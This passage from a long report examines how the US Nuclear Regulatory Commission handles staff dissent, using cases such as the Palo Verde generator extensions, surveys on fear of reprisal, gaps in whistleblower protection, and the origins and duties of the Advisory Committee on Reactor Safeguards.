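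None of this would reveal viable views that nobody raised. The agency could get some idea of those by having outside experts re-examine a sample of decisions that drew no objection, but that would cost far more than reviewing closed files.

The project gathered more than 400 concerns from interviews, surveys and earlier reviews. Harrison also found that the people who filed objections worried mostly about effectiveness, while the managers who ruled on them worried mostly about efficiency. Harrison called reconciling the two the project's biggest challenge. The shorter deadlines of March 2026 mainly address the managers' concern.

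### Decisions that stand while the procedures change

The first two DPOs closed under the revised program followed a pattern that recurs in later cases. One concerned pipe whip restraints at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. These are steel supports that stop a high-pressure pipe from thrashing if it breaks. The employee questioned whether the staff had properly reviewed the plant's analysis of metal fatigue in the restraints. The panel found that the staff's review was appropriate, but recommended that inspectors check the restraints again in a future inspection and that the agency improve its method for rating the significance of inspection findings.

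The other DPO led the NRC to plan changes in how it evaluates mock attacks on nuclear plants. Evaluators had focused on whether the guards defended their targets. Under the plan, they would use additional tools to find weaknesses in the guards' performance, even when the guards had won the exercise.

The 2008 objection seems to have had a similar result. A month after deciding it, the office head sent a subordinate a nine-page memo of tasks arising from the decision, although the employee who had objected appealed.

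Managers understandably prefer this kind of outcome, since new guidance applies to future applicants and leaves finished work alone. It can also be a real success for the employee, because a badly reasoned approval often reveals a gap in the instructions, and closing that gap may do more for safety than reversing the approval. But new guidance can also be a token concession, and the way to tell is to check whether the agency dealt with the employee's argument.

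In 2018, a panel considered a DPO about an inspection finding at the Columbia plant in Washington state. The panel addressed the employee's points one at a time. One was that the inspection report did not say who had identified an organizational problem at the plant. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) explains that the panel members read the relevant section, inferred that the company had identified the problem, and judged the employee's point unsubstantiated. But if three experts had to infer the answer, the employee had some reason to complain that it was missing. *Obstruction of Injustice*, by the watchdog group Union of Concerned Scientists, still credits staff who filed DPOs with exposing poor work by the NRC's regional office at both Columbia and the Cooper plant in Nebraska.

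### Running Palo Verde on one emergency generator

The best-documented case is from the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where each of the three reactors has two emergency diesel generators to power its safety equipment if the plant loses electricity from the grid. Early on December 15, 2016, workers were testing one of Unit 3's generators when a connecting rod broke. The engine threw out oil and pieces of metal and was wrecked.

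The reactor's license allowed it to run for ten days with one generator out of service. Repairs would take much longer, so the owner, Arizona Public Service, asked for more time. The NRC extended the limit to 21 days on December 23 and to 62 days on January 4. Randazzo (2017) reported in the *Arizona Republic* that the reactor ran for 57 days without the generator.

Troy Pruett, who filed DPOs against both extensions, ran the division in the NRC's regional office that oversees the resident inspectors at Palo Verde and other plants. He had worked for the agency for nearly 25 years. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) summarizes Pruett's argument that the extensions departed from the agency's regulations, procedures and practices. Lochbaum, then the director of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, was a persistent critic of the NRC, but he quotes and paraphrases the panel's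 report at length.

The technical dispute was about the single failure criterion, a basic rule of reactor design. It requires a plant to be able to survive certain severe accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe combined with a loss of grid power, even if one piece of safety equipment fails when it is needed. With two working generators, Unit 3 could lose either and still cope, but with only one it had no backup. Everyone accepted that a plant may run without this protection for a short time, as the ten-day limit allows. They disagreed about how far the NRC could extend that limit and what evidence would justify an extension.

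The panel had four members, one of whom Pruett had nominated. They could not agree that the staff should have approved the extensions, but a majority thought so. They also made 18 observations, many of which supported Pruett:

- The staff's own guidance told them not to review requests for more than 14 days, and they had not explained why they departed from it.
- For the first extension, they had not adequately documented why 21 days was acceptable, or how they had judged the risk that the same fault would disable the second generator.
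- They had not independently checked the company's risk calculation for the first extension.
- The company's risk calculation assumed that no other safety equipment would be out of service for tests or maintenance, which was inconsistent with NRC guidance.
- The panel could find no discernible difference between this request and one from the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan in 2015. The staff had planned to refuse that request, for 65 days, and the company had withdrawn it.

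On June 28, 2017, the head of the NRC's reactor office let the extensions stand. Lochbaum could not understand how the panel had concluded that Pruett was wrong after collecting so many reasons to agree with him.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than Lochbaum allows. Most of the observations are about guidance, documentation and consistency, and the staff could have made a safe decision but explained it badly. Pruett mainly claimed that the staff had not followed their own rules, and the panel gave him a good deal of support on that point. A majority of the panel disagreed with him about whether the reactor should have had to shut down as a result.

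The agency gave a fuller technical answer that September, in a letter to Lochbaum from Brian Holian, the acting head of the reactor office. Holian argued that the two plants differed. At Palo Verde, the company had identified the root cause of the failure and shown that the other generators did not share it, and the calculated risk met the NRC's criteria. The company had also brought in three portable generators and a diesel-driven pump, and put off maintenance that could wait. At D.C. Cook, the company could not identify the cause or rule out a shared fault. Holian also cited guidance from 1980 under which a plant does not have to meet the single failure criterion while one of its generators is within its permitted outage.

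In the same letter, the NRC conceded that its staff could have documented their Palo Verde review more clearly, and that their draft refusal for D.C. Cook had wrongly relied on the single failure criterion, which by Holian's account did not apply. The agency had therefore used contradictory reasoning in the two cases, as its critics had said, although it maintained that other facts justified the different results.

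Holian's account of what the staff knew in January 2017 seems slightly oversimplified. The second extension required the company to shut down the reactor if workers found that the fault could also disable the other generator, so the staff had evidently not ruled that out. Later that month, the agency ordered a special inspection, partly because the failure might have wider implications.

The inspectors' findings supported the decision. The inspection report, NRC's *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station* (2017), traces the failure to a fatigue crack in the connecting rod. The crack most probably originated from a misalignment of the crankshaft housing left over from a breakdown in 1986. The company had last scanned the rod with ultrasound in October 2013, when the crack was still too small to detect. It reviewed the history of the plant's other five generators and found no sign that they shared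 the problem. The inspectors found no violations and no way the company could reasonably have foreseen the failure.

This makes it likely that the remaining generator was as dependable as usual during those 57 days. It doesn't show that the staff had enough evidence when they approved the first extension, eight days after the engine broke. Pruett was objecting to a way of making decisions, and one good result is weak evidence that it was sound.

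Pruett's objection did lead to some changes. The day after the ruling, the head of the reactor office told managers to deal with the panel's recommendations, according to the NRC's later report on the work. By August, the office had an action plan for staff to consider whether to clarify the guidance on long one-time extensions, and whether to limit how long a plant could go without single-failure protection, however low the calculated risk. The plan had other causes, including a request from the commissioners for an update on how the staff used risk information. In June 2019, the office issued NRC's *Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Licensing Reviews* (2019), its first standing instruction on combining risk estimates with traditional engineering analysis. The instruction probably came from the same effort, but Pruett shouldn't get sole credit for it.

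The DPOs could not have affected the reactor's operation, because the ruling came more than four months after the generator was back in service, by about February 10. Even under the new goal of 21 business days, a DPO filed on the day of the second extension would not have produced a decision until early February, about a week before the repair was done. To change an emergency approval, an objection has to reach managers before they sign it.

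The sign-off sheet attached to Holian's letter shows that one reviewer, R. Mathew, remained unconvinced and filed a non-concurrence on the letter itself. NRC's *LTR-17-0038* (2017) is the file on Roy Mathew's petition against the extensions, which he had emailed to the agency that winter using a procedure open to any member of the public.

### When the objectors got their text

Some objections are much smaller. In 2013, NRC staff were finishing a nonbinding assessment of ideas for the Next Generation Nuclear Plant, a gas-cooled reactor that the Department of Energy was exploring. Three senior project managers who had helped prepare the assessment changed their minds about an omission after signing off.

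In a paper on which accidents a gas-cooled reactor should be designed to withstand, the Department of Energy had cited the commissioners' 1990 goal that a new water-cooled reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The objectors thought the paper used this goal in a confusing way, because the goal covers all accidents together, so each accident that contributes to the total has to be much rarer. They also objected that the Department had not mentioned the commissioners' 2004 guidance, which pointed to a frequency of about once in 100,000 years as the lower limit for the events a water-cooled plant must be designed for.

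The objectors believed that neither number was directly relevant to gas-cooled reactors, which would not suffer the same kind of rapid core damage. They had noticed the problem earlier but had not pursued it, which they now called shortsighted. They thought future NRC reviewers, who would mostly be familiar with water-cooled reactors, would recognize both numbers and might doubt an assessment that didn't explain them. The objectors proposed three paragraphs to clarify this.

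Their division director refused, saying the assessment already stated the staff's case well enough. Their supervisor agreed, writing on the form that the document was essentially complete and should not wait for further clarification. Neither claimed the three paragraphs were wrong.

Managers then delayed the document for other reasons, including work that followed the Fukushima accident in Japan. The NRC recorded on the form that the main reason for leaving out the paragraphs no longer applied because the document was already late. It agreed to add two of them as written and the third with changes.

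This case is one of the clearest published examples of objectors getting what they asked for. Their technical argument had not improved between the refusal and the acceptance, but accepting the request had become easier. An agency working to an 18-month limit will less often have a convenient delay for making a modest correction, so people who file objections may have to show that the correction is worth the time it takes.

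The concession also didn't end the disagreement. One of the three signed off, but the form lists the other two as still non-concurring, possibly because managers had by then rewritten major sections of the document for unrelated reasons. Staff filed a second non-concurrence on the document in 2014. The NRC published both forms with the finished assessment that July, so later readers can at least see the reviewers' concerns.

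### Two recent objections

The public may learn little about a non-concurrence even when the NRC releases the file, as a 2025 case shows. GE-Hitachi is developing a small water-cooled reactor, the BWRX-300. In September 2024, it asked the NRC to confirm the company's interpretation of a regulation. Managers in the division that handles new reactors told technical staff how to draft the reply, and some of the staff could not accept that direction. Two senior engineers and a branch chief filed a non-concurrence in April 2025, and a fourth employee, who was not on the sign-off list, helped write it.

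The NRC (2025) blacked out the exact question in the version it published. The remaining text concerns the definition of "safety-related" equipment, which a plant relies on to keep its cooling system intact, shut the reactor down safely, and prevent or limit a release of radiation in an accident. This equipment must meet special requirements for quality and reliability, so if the NRC reads the definition more narrowly, a company can build some of its equipment to a lower standard.

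The four argued that the managers' reading contradicted about 50 years of licensing practice, and that the earlier approvals GE-Hitachi had cited did not support it. They objected that the managers had looked only at the regulation's wording and ignored its purpose and history. They also questioned whether managers had the authority to adopt the new reading. In their view, it relaxed a requirement for every reactor in the country, which the NRC should do only through a formal rule, with public comment and a cost-benefit analysis. They proposed that the company request an exemption instead, so that the agency could judge this one design on its merits.

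The last argument does not depend on the blacked-out details. An exemption would affect a single applicant and require a justification, while a new interpretation could spread to other plants without anyone examining its effect on them. The managers' position also has some merit, because the staff shouldn't forbid something out of habit if the text of a regulation permits it. According to the objectors, the managers appealed to the agency's principles of good regulation and said the reply had to focus on what the regulation requires.

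The form shows that the process was completed and that the objectors still disagreed at the end. Readers outside the agency can follow the dispute over procedure but cannot check the precedents the technical case depends on.

Even less is public about an objection from the following winter. NRC inspectors at operating plants write up a problem as a formal finding only if it counts as "more than minor". King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, asked the commissioners to change that threshold and to build the test into the agency's method for rating a finding's significance, so that inspectors would apply it more consistently. The proposal was part of a package that would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent.

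King cited 25 years of data in support of the package. The yearly number of events that could have been precursors to a serious accident was about 60 percent lower than in 2000. Emergency and unplanned shutdowns since 2020 had occurred at about half the rate of the program's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings above the lowest level of significance had been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than in the 15 years before, partly because the agency had changed how it rated security problems. King added that the new line would affect only how inspectors documented matters of very low safety significance, and that companies would still have to correct every violation.

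Someone on the staff filed a non-concurrence about the new line. King told the commissioners that the staff had considered it, and attached the form and the response. The recommendation went forward. The attachment is not public, so nobody outside the agency can tell what the objection was or how well the decision-maker answered it. The commissioners voted for the changes on March 25, 2026, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls the changes the most substantial since the program began in 2000 and confirms that they include the new screening process.

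Unlike Pruett's, this objection reached the people with the final say before they voted. It may have been weak, and the data on plant performance are strong, but the change will make it harder to tell whether the objector had a point. Fewer problems seem likely to meet the new threshold, which would reduce the number of minor findings even if the plants run exactly as before. Checking the objection will therefore require measures that don't depend on what inspectors choose to write up, such as shutdowns and equipment failures, and those may take years to show a difference.

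## Why some staff stay silent or go outside the channels

Fear of the consequences may be one reason NRC staff file so few formal objections. In January 2018, the agency's Office of Enforcement circulated an internal study of that fear. Renee Pedersen, who had managed the non-concurrence and DPO processes for many years, wrote it shortly before retiring. Lochbaum requested a copy, and the agency released most of the text that June in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

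Pedersen worked with a group from the personnel, civil rights and legal offices, the Executive Director's office and the employees' union. She also drew on two decades of surveys, complaint figures, the agency's rules and the practices of other organizations. The group looked for steps managers could take to reduce the fear of reprisal, rather than steps they should take, so she included ideas that several members thought unnecessary.

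She concluded that the data suggested fear of reprisal might be keeping some employees from raising concerns. The data did not establish that reprisal was pervasive, or that the NRC had a "chilled work environment", meaning a chilling effect that goes beyond an isolated case.

### How employees answer the surveys

Much of Pedersen's evidence came from surveys of the whole workforce that the Inspector General has commissioned from outside consultants since 1998. The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC most of the time rose from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015. The share who believed that people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal rose from 37 percent in 2002 to 64 percent in 2015. But neither figure changed significantly between 2009 and 2015.

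Employees' answers to every question about the DPO program were less favorable in 2015 than in 2009 and 2012, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016). The survey received replies from 2,561 of 3,670 employees.

| Statement about the DPO program | Agreed in 2009 | Agreed in 2012 | Agreed in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would be willing to use it in appropriate circumstances | 70% | 69% | 62% |
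| It is effective | 53% | 51% | 47% |
| It functions properly | 41% | 43% | 37% |
| Senior management supports it | 62% | 59% | 49% |
| It has no negative effect on career development | 37% | 36% | 31% |

In 2015, 16 percent of employees said they would not use the DPO program, and 13 percent said the same of non-concurrence. Among those unwilling, 82 percent said they were concerned about negative consequences. Fear of consequences therefore deterred roughly one employee in eight. The figure could be higher, because about a fifth of the workforce was unsure about using the DPO program and the consultants did not ask them why.

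The Inspector General repeated the survey in February 2020, and 2,132 of 2,802 employees took part. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2020), scores fell in all 12 categories comparable with 2015, and the declines were the largest between any two surveys in the series. The score for the category covering non-concurrence and DPOs fell less than most, but under half of the answers in it were favorable. Confidence that managers properly resolve reported safety issues had dropped especially far since 2012.

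Senior and middle managers gave far more favorable answers than the workforce as a whole in nearly every category, while nonsupervisory employees were significantly less favorable about the dissent processes. A senior manager who relies on personal experience to judge how safe people feel speaking up will probably be too optimistic.

The federal government also surveys its employees every year. In 2017, 69 percent of the NRC staff who responded thought they could raise concerns or different opinions without negative consequences, and 17 percent did not. That was a slight improvement on 2016, when the figures were 65 and 20 percent.

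The agency has changed a lot since all these results were collected. The 2020 survey is almost seven years old, and in March 2025 the newest federal results listed on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Employee Satisfaction Surveys* page were from 2023. Both sets of results predate Executive Order 14300 and the faster dissent procedures of 2026. In interviews for the 2020 survey, some NRC leaders already thought fear of reprisal was becoming less of a problem than tighter schedules, which could lead staff to disagree about risk.

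### Correcting some of the figures

In surveys from 2009 and 2012, 69 percent of the NRC workforce were willing to use the DPO program and 15 percent were not, as Lochbaum (2015) correctly reported in *Chillin' at the NRC*. Two years later, Lochbaum (2017), in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, wrote that only 15 percent were willing. The Union of Concerned Scientists repeated the error in its online summary of the same title (2017), making the NRC look much worse than it was.

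Some other figures in the 2017 report also need care. It states that 39 percent of staff did not believe in 2012 that they could report the truth without fear of reprisal, but this counts everyone who did not agree with the statement, including people who had no opinion. The report also states that 53 percent of the workforce said in 2013 that their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. The Inspector General did not survey the workforce that year, so the number must come from some other, possibly much smaller, group. One of the most worrying figures, the 13 percent who feared reprisal in 2015 if they disclosed a suspected violation of the law, is consistent with the federal survey.

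Pedersen also overstated how many employees saw harm, writing that about a third believed the two processes harmed people's careers. In the survey she used, about a third believed that the DPO program did *not* harm careers and about half did not know, which leaves about 18 percent who thought it did.

The large group who did not know may matter as much as the 18 percent. So few employees file each year that most have never worked with anyone who did, so they have to guess what would happen if they filed. Someone with a mortgage who hopes for a promotion might not file even if they think punishment is unlikely.

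Lochbaum argues more broadly that the NRC tolerates levels of fear among its own staff that it would not accept at a nuclear plant. Pedersen's study supports this better than the mistaken 15 percent figure does. She explained that the NRC has historically treated a plant as potentially needing attention when 20 percent or more of its workers fear retaliation. She estimated that about 20 percent of NRC employees believed speaking up could lead to reprisal, which is about the level at which the NRC would consider looking into a plant.

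The comparison has limits, because the NRC did not step in at plants because of surveys alone. It usually also had complaints from workers or knew of serious equipment problems. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, the survey that Lochbaum cites came more than a year after workers found severe corrosion in the reactor.

### What happened to people who filed

The Office of Enforcement has twice sent anonymous surveys to employees who used the two processes. In the first, in 2013, 75 percent of respondents who had used non-concurrence said they had received poor performance reviews after filing, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Sixty-three percent felt excluded from work activities, a quarter thought they had missed out on promotions, and a quarter reported verbal abuse. Only 32 percent said managers had fully considered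 their views before making a decision.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the NRC blacked out the number of replies when it released Pedersen's study. The 75 percent could be six people out of eight or 30 out of 40. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply. The survey covered cases closed over about seven years, although Lochbaum's 2017 report describes the group as people who filed in 2013.

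A leaked, uncensored page gives slightly more detail about the DPO survey. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, noticed that the percentages for 2013 were all consistent with nine replies. Two of the nine said managers had excluded them from work activities, two said managers had moved them to a different job, and one reported a worse appraisal. These were apparently the same nine who had been so positive about getting a hearing. If so, at least a couple of people thought that management had listened to them and that they had still suffered for dissenting.

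The second survey covered cases closed from 2014 to 2016. On the DPO page, each answer was chosen by either 0 or 100 percent of respondents, so there may have been only one reply, although Lochbaum says more than one filer told him they had taken part. The trade publication Utility Dive accurately reported that all the responses described exclusion from work and missed promotions, but this could be one person's experience. A smaller share of non-concurrence filers than in the first survey thought filing had hurt their appraisals.

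In a 2010 audit, the Inspector General confirmed that several employees had received lower performance scores in the rating period right after they filed objections, but could not establish that filing was the reason. Government Executive reported that the Inspector General had substantiated several of the claims, but didn't mention that the auditors could not establish the cause.

An NRC spokesman responded to the 2014 coverage by citing the head of the agency's risk analysis division, who had filed a non-concurrence that year and still had the same job. This is a counterexample, but a division head has more standing than most people who might file. An ordinary engineer depends on one or two managers for ratings, assignments and promotion.

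Official complaints of reprisal for raising concerns were rare. Pedersen asked the relevant offices and the union about the previous three years and found what appeared to be five. The NRC kept no central record, and two offices might have counted the same complaint. It also had not asked all its staff whether they had experienced reprisal. Of the departing employees who answered an exit survey between January 2014 and March 2017, 7 percent said fear of reprisal was one factor in their decision to leave.

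### Career, futility, effort and colleagues

Pedersen argued that a perceived reprisal can do as much damage as a real one. Suppose an employee repeatedly disagrees with a decision, and shortly afterward a supervisor cancels the employee's training because the budget has run out. The employee and everyone who hears the story may see this as punishment. Even though the supervisor did nothing wrong, the next person with a concern is less likely to mention it. Pedersen is probably right about the effect on filing, though the remedies differ. A supervisor who made a fair decision needs to explain it, while one who retaliated needs disciplining.

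In focus groups for the 2015 survey, many participants thought they risked their careers by elevating a concern. Many employees said that disagreeing with a manager would most likely damage both their careers and their relationship with that manager. Junior professional and support staff appeared especially doubtful about the dissent processes in the 2020 results, where their scores in that category were ten points below the agency average.

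Other employees hold back because they don't expect an objection to change the decision. Some of the 2015 participants believed that the agency had created non-concurrence to document disagreement and that the process had no influence on decisions. Harrison treated this as a separate problem from fear. Even with protection against reprisal, an employee who expects managers to sign the document anyway has no reason to file.

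The NRC recognized the same two problems at nuclear plants. In a 2003 letter that Lochbaum quotes, it explained that workers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had kept quiet for fear of retaliation. Workers at Davis-Besse raised problems, but little was done about them. At both plants, safety problems went uncorrected for years.

Harrison recommended that the NRC be more open about how every objection turned out, to address the belief that objecting is futile. The US Food and Drug Administration's drug center had improved its survey results by making differing opinions much more visible. Openness might also help the half of the workforce who did not know whether filing was bad for a career. It would build confidence only if the outcomes were good, because employees who read case files in which nothing changed would have more reason not to file.

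The work of preparing a written case can also deter staff. An internal assessment in 2014 found that many employees were confused about which process to use and how to use it. The filing can then be used against its author. In one of Pedersen's hypothetical examples, a supervisor wants to lower an employee's communication rating because their non-concurrence was badly written. Pedersen thought an adviser should first ask whether the employee's other writing had the same faults. An engineer who writes poorly could therefore have good reason not to file, even if their concern about a pump is correct.

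Some employees who had filed formal objections told the Office of Enforcement that co-workers shunned them afterwards. This may be because a non-concurrence can hold up a document that colleagues have spent months on, and because senior managers then see that the team is said to have made a mistake. A formal objection also takes a disagreement from co-workers to senior managers. Employees in the 2020 survey were generally comfortable disagreeing with co-workers, but the 2014 assessment found that employees became less comfortable as they dealt with higher levels of management.

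Harrison recommended appointing an ombudsman, as NASA, the Food and Drug Administration and Pfizer had done, to help people find informal and more creative solutions. An ombudsman could tell an employee which process fits their concern and perhaps resolve it before it divides a team, but would do little for someone who has already tried talking without success.

### Where the protections stop

Federal whistleblower law forbids an agency to retaliate against an employee for disclosing information that the employee reasonably believes is evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law protects the employee even if the belief is mistaken, and the employee doesn't have to go through the chain of command. The Office of Special Counsel, which is independent of the NRC, can investigate and prosecute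 violations. The NRC's contract with its union also forbids retaliation for using the Open Door Policy, non-concurrence or the DPO program.

Many technical objections don't fit easily into the categories in that law. An engineer who thinks a safety margin should be larger may not be alleging a violation or a specific danger. The Energy Reorganization Act is a better match because it covers almost anything an employee does to prevent nuclear harm, but it is unclear whether NRC employees can rely on it. The Department of Labor handles complaints under the act. According to its guidance, sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can bring a claim against the federal government without its consent, probably prevents the department from investigating the NRC. In 2015 the NRC taught its staff that the act protected them, but it removed that material from the training in 2017 because the law was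 unsettled. The department may therefore be unable to help an NRC employee who files a complaint, even within the 180-day limit.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study identified several other gaps as of early 2018:

- The union contract covered only employees in the bargaining unit. It did not mention harassment by co-workers, or retaliation against someone who raised a concern without using one of the formal processes.
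- The agency's anti-harassment policy dealt with race, sex, age and similar characteristics, and did not apply to harassment over a technical disagreement. The NRC looked into every one of the roughly 30 complaints a year it received under that policy, but had no equivalent procedure for dissent.
- The directives on dissent told managers to act on reports of reprisal but did not give anyone the authority to investigate them.
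- The Inspector General could decline to investigate an allegation and pass it to management, possibly to the very managers the employee had accused. A grievance could also end up with them.

Employees who signed the NRC's confidentiality agreements might also have wrongly concluded that they could not report wrongdoing. Federal law requires such agreements to include an anti-gag clause, which tells employees that signing does not take away their right to report it. In September 2024, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Use of Anti-gag Clauses* found that the agency's agreements involving federal employees did not comply with this law.

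### The NRC's response to the study

An NRC spokesman told Utility Dive that the agency considered an open working environment critical to its success, and acknowledged that the study had found room for improvement. In June 2018, Victor McCree, then Executive Director for Operations, ordered work on seven of Pedersen's nine proposals.

The two proposals he left out were an annual award for supporting dissent and an advisory panel on personnel decisions. The panel would have helped supervisors check for signs of retaliation before they lowered someone's rating or moved them to another job. In 2004, the owner of the Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey told the NRC that it had created a similar board to review proposed discipline, promotions and transfers. A panel might have slowed routine personnel decisions, and some members of Pedersen's group opposed it. But it was the proposal aimed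 most directly at preventing retaliation, while most of the others involved training, surveys or communication.

Congress then passed a law requiring the agency to report on its progress. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2019 *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* described plans for a month-long campaign to promote the agency's dissent processes, along with a review of staff training. The agency had decided to create an advisory group on dissent but had not yet formed it.

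Pedersen had proposed a comprehensive policy for preventing, investigating and dealing with reprisal against anyone who raised a concern. In response, the NRC planned a "neutral fact-finding process" for people who alleged retaliation for using the formal channels. An employee whose manager punished them for speaking up in a meeting might not qualify. The agency had not decided how the process would work, and expected the Executive Director to choose an approach by the end of June 2019.

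The NRC also told Congress that a group of managers had compared the 2015 survey with the federal surveys of 2016 and 2017. The managers found neutral to slightly positive trends in willingness to use the dissent processes and recommended no further areas for action. The federal results had improved between 2016 and 2017, but in the 2015 survey, where staff were asked specifically about the DPO program, willingness to use it had fallen seven points since 2012. The managers' conclusion was more favorable than the evidence justified, and the Inspector General's next survey, about 14 months after they finished their review, showed a general decline.

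### Taking a concern outside

According to Pedersen, employees who are afraid to raise a concern inside the agency may say nothing, behave disruptively, or go to Congress, interest groups or the media. Lochbaum wrote in 2018 that in all but one of his years at the Union of Concerned Scientists, more NRC employees had contacted him than workers from all nuclear plants combined. This may be partly because a plant worker whose employer ignores a problem can take it to the NRC, while an NRC employee has no comparable regulator to turn to.

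Going outside the channels can work quickly when the problem is the agency's own conduct. At a hearing one morning in June 2014, Senator Edward Markey cited the survey of people who had filed non-concurrences, and the NRC published it that evening. Markey said that whistleblowers from many of the agency's offices had been contacting his staff and felt that the NRC systematically retaliated against them. Publicity like this can get a document released, but it is less suited to settling an engineering dispute, because a senator's staff can rarely check a flood calculation.

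A dispute over flooding at the Oconee plant in South Carolina suggests that employees can suffer for going public. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that an NRC risk analyst publicly raised concerns about the flood risk there, and that the agency responded with harassment, intimidation and investigation. The investigators found no wrongdoing, but the analyst then faced significant barriers to their career. The organization says the inspector who filed several non-concurrences about earthquakes at Diablo Canyon was treated in much the same way.

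This is a critic's account, and an agency sometimes has to investigate how restricted information got out. If the account is broadly right, though, the inspector who used the official channel was no better protected than the analyst who went public. Employees who heard about both cases would have had little reason to think that following the rules would keep them safe.

Secrecy makes it harder for staff to decide whether to go outside the channels. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) also accused the NRC of improperly withholding documents for a decade, including many about safety problems. If the evidence for a concern is in a restricted document, an employee can't fully explain the concern in public without risking an investigation. Staff can instead use the public petition process, as Roy Mathew did against the Palo Verde extensions. A petition creates a record outside the dissent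 program, but the NRC still decides it.

Staff sometimes stay silent because they haven't noticed a problem. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking coolant had eaten through nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's metal lid, leaving a layer about a quarter of an inch thick to hold in the cooling water. Lochbaum's account mentions no formal objection by NRC staff to letting the plant run, and it attributes the agency's failure to inattention. The NRC considered Davis-Besse one of the safest plants in the region, if not the country, and had moved its oversight resources elsewhere. If nobody at the agency was looking closely enough to disagree, better protection for dissenters would not have helped much.

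At Millstone, by contrast, the NRC knew about a problem. The license for Unit 1 required workers to let used fuel cool for 150 hours after a shutdown before moving it to a storage pool. They often started earlier and routinely moved the whole core, which produced more heat than the pool's cooling system was designed to handle. According to Lochbaum, the NRC tolerated this under a policy of "no blood, no foul" until the Inspector General identified the violations. All three reactors shut down in early 1996 to deal with safety problems, and Unit 1 never restarted.

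The Inspector General could act because the office can investigate without a disputed document, which non-concurrence and the DPO program both require. If managers let a bad practice continue without writing down that they accept it, an employee may have to get them to put their position in writing before there is a document to object to.

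## How the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews a reactor and writes its letters

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reviews a new reactor whether or not anyone on the NRC staff has objected to it, and the law requires its conclusions to be made public. Congress created both rules in 1957, after a dispute about the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan.

### The Fermi 1 report

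Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026) recount the committee's early history in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*. Meserve is a former chairman of the NRC. In 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set up an expert group to advise it on reactor hazards. The physicist Edward Teller led the group for six years and later called it "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop". In 1953, the AEC merged it with a committee on reactor sites to form the ACRS. The AEC did not have to publish the new committee's reports.

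In January 1956, a group of utilities that included Detroit Edison applied to build Fermi 1, a fast breeder reactor cooled by liquid sodium. In June, the ACRS told the AEC there was "insufficient information" to be confident the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The committee was unsure whether the applicants could resolve the problems before the reactor was due to start operating, and recommended that the AEC expand its own breeder experiments.

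The AEC treated the report as internal advice. Commissioner Thomas Murray told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy what the experts had concluded, and the Joint Committee demanded a copy. The AEC offered one only if the members kept it confidential, and they refused. It also turned down a request from Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams. After the company agreed to run tests on the open questions, the commissioners voted three to one on August 2 to grant a construction permit, with Murray dissenting. The conditional permit required the company to settle the safety concerns before it could get an operating license.

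The NRC made a similar decision 70 years later, when it allowed TerraPower to build another sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer while finishing its research. Both permits can be reasonable. But the governor of Michigan could not read the experts' doubts about Fermi 1 before the vote, whereas anyone could read the ACRS letter on Kemmerer months before the commissioners authorized the permit.

Senator Clinton Anderson ordered a study of the AEC's procedures by the Joint Committee's staff. The AEC had argued that the ACRS might give less candid advice if its reports were public. The staff thought it unreasonable to suppose that experts would change their findings because of publication, and added that a published report would give people a proper basis for cross-examination at a hearing. In March 1957, a vice president of the insurer Liberty Mutual told the Joint Committee that experts might decline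 to serve if their reports drew them into public controversy. The head of General Electric's atomic products division supported publication. Later that year, Congress required the reports to be published, as part of a law that also dealt with liability for reactor accidents.

### What the Atomic Energy Act requires

The committee's duties come from two sections of the Atomic Energy Act. Under section 29, it advises the Commission on the hazards of proposed and existing reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate. Under section 182b, it must review every license application for a commercial power reactor or a testing facility, and some other applications if the Commission refers them. Its report goes into the application's record and is public, except for any classified parts.

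The AEC read the 1957 law as also requiring a review of every change to a permit or license, so the committee soon had to consider minor technical amendments. A lawyer for General Electric proposed letting the committee decide which applications to review, arguing that if the staff controlled what the committee saw, people would doubt that it was an effective check on the staff. Congress instead changed the law in 1962, and since then the committee has had to review an amendment only if the Commission considers it advisable.

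The NRC later issued regulations that also require the ACRS to review standard reactor designs and applications to renew a reactor's license. The NRC can drop these added reviews itself, but only Congress can remove a review that the Act requires.

### Members and support staff

The Commission appoints up to 15 members for four-year terms. They are experts in different aspects of reactor safety and plant operation, and they work part-time, for at most 130 days a year. Because they are special government employees, federal ethics law bars them from taking part in matters in which they have a financial interest, unless they have a waiver or an exemption. They may still have past ties to the industry. Few people understand sodium-cooled reactors well, for example, and many of those who do probably learned by working for a company or laboratory that wanted to build one.

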